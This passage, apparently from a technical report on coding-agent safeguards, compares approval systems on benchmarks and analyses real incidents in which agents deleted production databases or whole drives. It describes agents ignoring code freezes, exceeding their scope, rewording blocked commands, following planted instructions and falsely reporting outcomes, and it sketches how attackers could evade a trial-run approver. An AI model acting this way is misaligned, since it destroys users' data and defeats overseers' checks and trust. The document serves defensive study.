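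The compiled tools explain part of this. Nobody can predict much about what a program does without its source code, and the model blocked every compiled twin. But it also blocked about half of the twins whose scripts it could read in full. Wu and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty, since predicting one effect of a script doesn't rule out others. An approver that errs towards blocking then blocks the harmless version too.

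Removing the comparison of old and new file contents from the report raised harmful outcomes from 7.8% to 13.7%. The whole increase came from tools that overwrote a file, which the report then showed only as a change in file size.

### SABER's tasks

The twins differ in only one hidden piece of code, but ordinary work has more varied hazards. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents 716 tasks in small software projects, each with its own files, settings and often a Git history. In 289 tasks, someone has planted instructions in a project file or a tool's output. Another 186 have no attacker, but the agent can choose a risky way to do a reasonable job, such as resetting a whole database instead of changing one table. In the remaining 241, a note or setting in the project shows that the user's request would be dangerous to carry out as written.

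Hu and colleagues judge the whole run rather than the agent's final answer. Their software uses fixed rules to search for harmful commands and harmful changes to the project, and a language model checks for harm the rules miss. Of the 13 models they tested without an approver, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but it still caused harm in 54.7% of runs, not counting runs where it failed to do the task or refused needlessly. Newer versions of the leading models in that test have since replaced them.

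Wu and colleagues used the 682 tasks that need only a shell. They first corrected the software that judges the runs, because it parsed some commands incorrectly. For example, it split commands at pipe characters even inside quotation marks, so it treated a search for a program's name as running that program. Their rates cover the tasks on which every system received a verdict.

| Safeguard | Harmful outcome | Completed without harm | Stopped or asked before harm | Commands blocked |
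| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 9.1% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 47.9% | 13.6% | 11.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 18.3% | 10.1% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 14.1% | – |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 19.1% | 23.7% |

Caper's advantage is smaller here, partly because the agent did less harm to begin with. Harm fell by about two thirds, but the share of tasks the agent completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%, because it more often stopped or asked the user. Caper also blocked nearly a quarter of all commands, more than twice auto mode's rate. SABER includes no harmless twins, so nobody knows how many of these blocks were unnecessary. With the original judging software, the rate of harmful outcomes was 9.0% for Caper and 16.0% for auto mode, so the corrections don't account for the difference.

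The advantage also varies with the type of harm. In tasks about leaking information, 4.3% ended in harm with Caper and 18.5% with auto mode. In tasks about destroying data, the rates were almost equal, at 14.3% and 13.0%, possibly because the report compares old and new contents only for small text files. In one case that Wu and colleagues describe, a migration command also dropped three tables from a database, and the report showed only that the file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The model correctly guessed that data had been lost, but a legitimate clean-up can also shrink a database.

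### One run, without a network

Caper's report describes one run in one environment, and a later run may differ. Caper produces a new report if the agent runs the tool again, but not if a developer later starts it from a terminal. Wu and colleagues instruct the model to look for a command's delayed effects, such as code that will run at the next build. But Caper examines only shell commands, so if the agent plants harmful code with a file edit, Caper can catch it only when a later command runs it.

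Restoring a snapshot recovers the container's files, but it can't unsend a message or recover a database deleted from another company's server, so Caper turns the network off. Without a network, many legitimate commands fail, including package installations, deployments and pushes to a remote repository. The team using Caper could allow connections to package servers, since restoring the snapshot removes anything downloaded, but a download request can still carry private data out.

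For other requests, Wu and colleagues suggest a recording proxy that captures the request and returns a placeholder answer. The model could then see that a command tries to delete a remote database before the database is affected. But actually deleting it would still require sending the request again after approval, when the server's state might have changed. The program might also have behaved differently if it had received a real answer. Checking remote effects this way is therefore still a kind of prediction, although a better-informed one, and limited credentials remain the firmer protection.

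Neither of Wu and colleagues' benchmarks includes an attacker who knows about Caper. Such an attacker could write a tool that detects the container and does nothing harmful there, or delays the damage, or spreads it over several commands that each look harmless. Text in a changed file can also reach the approving model through the report, and might lead it to allow the command. Wu and colleagues tell the model to treat everything it receives as evidence, not instructions, but they haven't tested how well this works against deliberate attempts to manipulate it.

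### Effects and the user's request

A record of a command's effects doesn't make a weak approving model reliable. When Wu and colleagues gave a weaker model this record, its false blocks fell from 53.9% to 4.9% of the twins, but harmful outcomes rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The model had been blocking harmless and harmful commands alike, and with the record it allowed more of both.

Even a capable model needs to know the purpose of an effect, because the report of a deletion looks the same whether or not the user asked for it. Hu and colleagues make a similar point about resetting a database, which is routine during development but catastrophic in production. Their agents often missed this kind of context. In the scenario where the project contained a warning, 82.5% of the runs that counted ended in harm, the highest rate of the three scenarios.

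In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, asking the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) doesn't authorise it to overwrite the shared history of a branch. A complete report of the effects would not have prevented these errors, because the reviewer had already identified roughly what the command would do.

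The twin test provides little evidence about this problem. Its harmful tools always damage a file unrelated to the request, so the model can reject them knowing little about the request. That may be why it did well with only the command and the observed effects. Adding the conversation raised harmful outcomes from 1.0% to 7.8%. Some of this increase may be chance, but a request can also give a model reasons to excuse damage. Wu and colleagues also left out 39 candidate tasks in which the tool copied files and then deleted the originals, because the request asked for the move. That was reasonable for a test that needs clear answers, but approvers have the most trouble when the damage is closely related to the request. All three projects in which Claude Code accepted the damage under YoloFS involved damage of this kind.

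If the user's request doesn't make clear whether to allow a command, the approver can ask the user. Showing the user a record of the command's effects would work better than showing the command itself. A prompt showing that `make clean` will delete the source code and the project's history gives the user a reason to refuse. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Zhong and colleagues tested this with people. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment on routine tasks, a program answered every permission prompt with "allow."

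## Accidents with coding agents and what command rules still prevent

In the tests of Caper and YoloFS, researchers planted the damage, so they knew where to look for it. Accidents in ordinary use leave weaker evidence, often a user's posts and an explanation the agent wrote afterwards. But users, companies and reporters have described three accidents from 2025 and 2026 in enough detail to compare the safeguards.

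### Replit's production database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from a user's descriptions. The agent then deleted the app's production database, which held live records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after some database queries had returned nothing. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nobody may change the software, and his instructions to the agent included eleven warnings in capital letters. Nothing outside the model enforced the freeze. The app's preview and live versions shared one database, which Lemkin hadn't realised, so the agent's normal development access also covered the live data.

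The agent told him that he could not recover the data, but he restored it with Replit's rollback function. Fortune (2025) also reported that the agent admitted it had panicked and run commands without permission. The admission is weak evidence, because an agent that was wrong about the rollback may also be wrong about its own reasons.

A rule requiring approval for commands that delete tables might have stopped the agent. But building an app involves deleting and recreating tables, so Lemkin would probably have seen approval prompts for days, with no sign that any concerned live data. Limits on file access would not have applied, because the agent sent its commands to a database it was supposed to use. Giving the agent credentials only for a separate test database would have prevented the loss.

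Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that separation within days, along with better rollback and a planning-only mode. Replit now documents that the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. The variable that holds the database's address, `DATABASE_URL`, has a different value in development and production. A command that takes the address from this variable reaches test data when the agent runs it and live data only in the published app, so the command's dependence on state protects the user.

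However, when the user publishes the app, Replit makes the same structural changes to the production database that the agent made to the test database, including deleting tables. It first flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a migrated copy of the production database, and waits for approval. The user still has to pay attention, because Replit deletes a renamed table's data unless the user confirms that the change is a rename.

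### A drive lost while clearing a cache

In November 2025 a photographer in Greece was using Google's Antigravity, a coding tool built around an agent, to write a program that sorts photographs into folders by rating. According to Windows Central, the program's server needed a restart, which required deleting its cache first. The agent's deletion command removed everything on the photographer's D: drive.

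The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports that Google's coding agent deleted the contents of a user's drive. The agent said its command had targeted the root of the drive instead of the project folder. The files bypassed the Recycle Bin, so the user couldn't recover them, although he had copies of most of them on another drive. He had been using Turbo mode, in which Antigravity runs commands without asking. Google told The Register that it was investigating.

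A sandbox that allowed writes only in the project folder would have limited the loss to the project. So would a separate user account, like the one Codex creates on Windows, if it had no rights to the rest of the drive. A trial run would have shown that a command meant to clear a cache would delete everything on the drive.

A deny rule against deleting the root of a drive is easy to write and almost never blocks legitimate commands, but whether it matches a command depends on how the agent writes the path. In one case collected by Zhong and colleagues, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell replaces an unquoted `~` with that directory's path. A rule matching the path itself would not have blocked the command, because the path did not appear in it.

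### One request at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. In April 2026, an agent in Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's production database while working on a task in the company's staging environment, which is used for testing. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane wrote that a single request to the hosting company Railway had removed the database and all its volume-level backups in nine seconds. He blamed Cursor and Railway as well as the agent.

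According to reports in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI systems, the agent had used an access token with broad permissions. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup and began to rebuild its customers' reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data and broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*.

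A token valid only for the staging environment would have made the request fail. A network limit would have blocked it only if its list of allowed addresses left out Railway's, which an agent working on a system hosted there may well need. Command rules were a poor fit because many programs can send such a request. Asking a person to approve it could have helped, but only if the approval prompt made clear that the request concerned production. A trial run with the network off would have shown an attempt to contact Railway, but not what Railway would do. Delaying the deletion on Railway's servers gives users a chance to undo a mistake, as a snapshot does for local files.

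| Accident | Command rule | Limits on files and networks | Narrower credentials | Trial run |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Replit | Perhaps, with many prompts | No | Yes | Yes, on a copy of the database |
| Antigravity | Perhaps, depending on how the agent wrote the path | Yes, for everything outside the project | Yes, through a restricted account | Yes, if someone checked the result |
| PocketOS | Unlikely | Only if Railway was off the list | Yes | Partly |

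Other accidents are harder to judge, because deciding whether a rule would have matched takes the exact command and the permission settings, preferably from a log. Vanlightly recounts on his website how, soon after the Replit case, Gemini CLI deleted the files of Anurag Gupta, who was only trying it out. In *CRITICAL BUG* (2026), an unconfirmed post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that Antigravity wiped the C: drive of a Windows laptop on 21 July 2026 during routine work with downloads and map data.

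### What 290 public reports have in common

Accidents become famous when the losses are large, so the famous ones are a poor guide to what usually goes wrong. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of file misuse by 13 agent products. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a flaw that nobody had shown to cause harm.

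Agents overwrote files in 44% of the 207 reports of harm or attacks, deleted files in 39%, and leaked secrets in 17%. The harm stayed inside the project, where a sandbox normally lets an agent write, in 58% of the reports and reached beyond it in the rest. Of the reports where the outcome was known, 40% involved data that nobody could recover.

In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as though nothing had happened. In another 11%, it made false claims, as Replit's agent did about the rollback. So users can't count on an agent to report an accident.

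Zhong and colleagues also counted causes, and one report can have several:

- In 130 reports the model took a wrong action, such as deleting files that the user had asked it to rename.
- In 56 it did not follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of those, the instruction had dropped out of the model's context when the harness shortened a long conversation.
- In 52 a command filter misjudged the effect of a command.
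- In 77 the agent used a shell command for something the harness restricted in its built-in tools.
- In 80 the user had approved actions in advance, so nobody reviewed them.
- In 21 the model followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a file or web page.

These counts don't measure how well any safeguard works. If a deny rule stops a deletion, the user has nothing to report, so the collection includes command filters' failures but not their successes. It also has no count of sessions in which nothing went wrong.

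### How often ordinary sessions go wrong

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring a rate in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories whose developers had published their logs. A language model searched the logs and found 16,118 episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Human reviewers checked a sample of 200 episodes and judged 93% genuine.

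In 38.33% of the episodes, the agent violated a constraint the developer had stated. In 10.20%, it went beyond the request, for example by changing code when the developer had only asked a question about it. The only losses in 90.50% of the episodes were effort and trust. The agent damaged the project or another system in 1,372 episodes, about one for every 15 sessions, and nearly all of that damage was easy to reverse.

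Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, or one in about 1,900 sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could, from chance alone, be anywhere between roughly one in 1,000 and one in 3,700. The language model's severity labels also matched those of human experts only 64% of the time. The logs come from developers who chose to publish them, and they omit any damage the developer didn't mention to the agent.

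Even at one in 1,900 sessions, a company whose developers run 500 sessions a day would expect such an episode about every four days. Tang and colleagues attribute the low rate partly to developers who step in early. Of the episodes with a visible resolution, 91.49% ended only after the developer objected, and people who leave an agent to work alone lose that protection.

In most of the 11 cases, the agent did something the developer had not permitted. One agent finalised a software release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's Git history and deleted uncommitted work. In five cases, the agent damaged something outside the developer's machine and project, where a local sandbox offers little protection.

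### When agents do more than the user asked

Logs show what an agent did, but not what it would have done with other settings. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 500 harmless tasks, each with a tempting way to go too far. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a directory that contains temporary files and `.env.old`, the only copy of some production passwords. A careful agent would delete the temporary files and ask about the rest, but Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 deleted everything.

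The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent exceeded its authority, for three models that each ran in four harnesses.

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same model went too far in 1.1% of tasks in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenHands asking the user before it continues. Its agents still completed slightly more tasks than the others. However, the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out. Qu and colleagues also disabled the harnesses' permission checks, so the 27.7% describes what the agent attempts when nothing restrains it, not the risk to someone using Claude Code in Manual mode.

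The software that judged the runs was also too strict. When a person rechecked 50 runs, only 76% of the violations it had flagged were real, and all the errors came from one type of task.

In a smaller set of 76 tasks, agents exceeded their authority much less often when the prompt stated what they were allowed to touch. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 3.9% of tasks with the scope stated and 15.8% without it. For GLM-4.6 the rates were 0% and 17.1%, but the difference shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 when Qu and colleagues also varied other features of the tasks. Stating the scope takes one sentence and probably helps, though Lemkin's eleven warnings show that it can fail.

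*SNARE* (2026) reports a higher figure, with overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs on harmless tasks. Its method directs more runs towards the tasks that most often trigger this behaviour, so the figure measures how easily agents become overeager and can't be used to estimate how often they do so in ordinary work.

### What command rules do well

A command rule takes almost no time to apply, because the harness compares strings without calling a model. Even CARE's scoring took only milliseconds, while the model in Caper typically took about three seconds per decision, which adds up to about ten minutes over 200 commands.

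People can also read a rule in advance. A team can keep its rules in the repository, discuss each change like any other code change, and check after an accident which rule applied. A model's decisions are harder to review this way because nobody can tell from its instructions whether it will allow the next command.

A rule in a settings file also stays in force throughout a long session. In the 28 reports where an instruction had dropped out of the model's context, a better model would not have helped, because it would no longer have had the instruction either. But most of the constraints that developers state can't be written as command rules. In the logs that Tang and colleagues studied, developers told agents to stop asking for confirmation, or to change a database query in one narrow way, and no pattern on command text can express either instruction.

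Where a constraint does concern a command, a rule written after an agent's first mistake is likely to be needed again, because mistakes tend to repeat. After a session with at least one misalignment episode, the next session in the same repository had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. The tendency was strongest for malformed commands and wrong paths, which recurred in the next session about four times as often as chance would predict when both sessions had some episode.

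Rules work best for operations that are rare, serious and easy to name. Publishing a release, for example, usually takes one well-known command, and an agent that publishes by mistake will probably use that command. People also publish too rarely to tire of the approval prompt. A sandbox or credential that permits intended releases also permits accidental ones.

A prompt is justified here under the inequality for when to ask, p × q × H > B. Suppose that one release in 50 is unintended, that undoing it takes eight hours, and that people refuse an unwanted command only 13.6% of the time, as Anthropic's testers did. A ten-second prompt saves an average of 0.02 × 0.136 × 28,800 seconds, or about 78 seconds. People who see few prompts probably refuse more often than that, which would increase the saving.

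### Mistakes and deliberate attacks

The same deny list can protect well against mistakes and poorly against an attacker. Suppose an agent sometimes deletes files by mistake, and that 80% of these deletions use `rm`, 12% use a Git command, and 8% happen inside scripts. (These numbers are only for illustration.) If fᵢ is the share of mistakes that take form i, and B is the set of forms the list blocks, then

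share of mistakes stopped = the sum of fᵢ over all i in B

A deny list that blocks `rm` and the Git command stops 92% of the accidents. Every deny list has gaps, but they hardly matter here because the agent rarely hits them by chance.

The list's 92% is an average over the agent's habits, so it doesn't apply when an attacker influences what the agent proposes. Someone who hides instructions in a web page can ask every time for a form of the command that the list omits. The list then stops almost none of the attacks, unless the attacker is careless.

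An agent that rewords a refused command falls between these cases. Let c be the share of mistakes that the list blocks at first, r the chance that the agent then tries another form, and u the chance that this form gets through. The list stops

c × (1 − r × u)

With c = 0.92, r = 0.3 and u = 0.5, it stops about 78% of the mistakes instead of 92%. A harness can reduce r by telling the agent that the user doesn't want the effect, as Caper does when it blocks a command. The harness can also end the task after a refusal, which brings r to zero but wastes the session if the refusal was wrong.

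In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, wrong actions by the model outnumber hidden instructions by 130 to 21. The real proportion of attacks may be higher, because a stolen password is harder to notice than a deleted project. In 8% of the reports that describe the user's awareness, the affected user never found out. Security researchers reported those cases, which typically involved credentials leaking with no visible sign.

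### Two safeguards that miss the same commands

Since every safeguard misses something, developers combine them. Suppose that command rules stop 90 of 100 harmful commands and an automated reviewer would also stop 90 on its own. If the reviewer catches 90% of the ten commands that the rules missed, only one gets through, but if it misses the same ten, they all do.

Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If m₁ and m₂ are the shares that the two safeguards miss, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

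share that gets past both = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

With both shares at 0.1, this becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation between the misses | Harmful commands out of 100 that get past both |
| :--- | :--- |
| 0 (independent) | 1 |
| 0.25 | about 3 |
| 0.5 | 5 or 6 |
| 1 (the same commands) | 10 |

Even a modest correlation triples the number of commands that get through. With a third safeguard that also stops 90%, 1 in 1,000 would get through if all three were independent, but 100 in 1,000 if they all missed the same commands.

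Safeguards tend to miss the same commands when they rely on the same information. If 90 of 100 harmful commands look dangerous and ten look like `make clean`, a command rule, a model that reads the command and a tired person who reads the prompt can all recognise the 90, but none of them has any evidence about the ten. In Wu and colleagues' test with hidden damage, CARE and auto mode together could have stopped at most 5.9% of the damaging commands, even if they had never caught the same one. A safeguard that observes or limits effects doesn't depend on the same information, so it has a better chance of catching the rest.

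One decision can also disable several safeguards at once, which safety engineers call a common cause failure. In the Antigravity accident, Turbo mode had removed every approval prompt. At PocketOS, one request deleted both the database and the backups meant to protect against its loss. The three-month-old backup survived and was of some use because the same request could not delete it.

The causes that Zhong and colleagues counted often overlap. The model was a cause in 168 of the 290 reports, the harness in 218 and the user's review in 105, an average of 1.7 causes per report. This overlap doesn't show how strongly the failures are correlated, because the collection includes only accidents where every safeguard in the path failed or was missing. Even the failures of independent safeguards would overlap in such a collection.

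A team can estimate the correlation for its own setup by testing each safeguard separately with the same harmful commands in a disposable copy of a project. If two safeguards each allow about ten of 100 commands, they would both allow about one if their misses were independent, and about ten if they missed the same commands. A hundred commands are enough to tell these cases apart, but too few to distinguish one shared miss from three. The test commands need to include some whose text looks harmless, or safeguards that only read text will seem better than they are.
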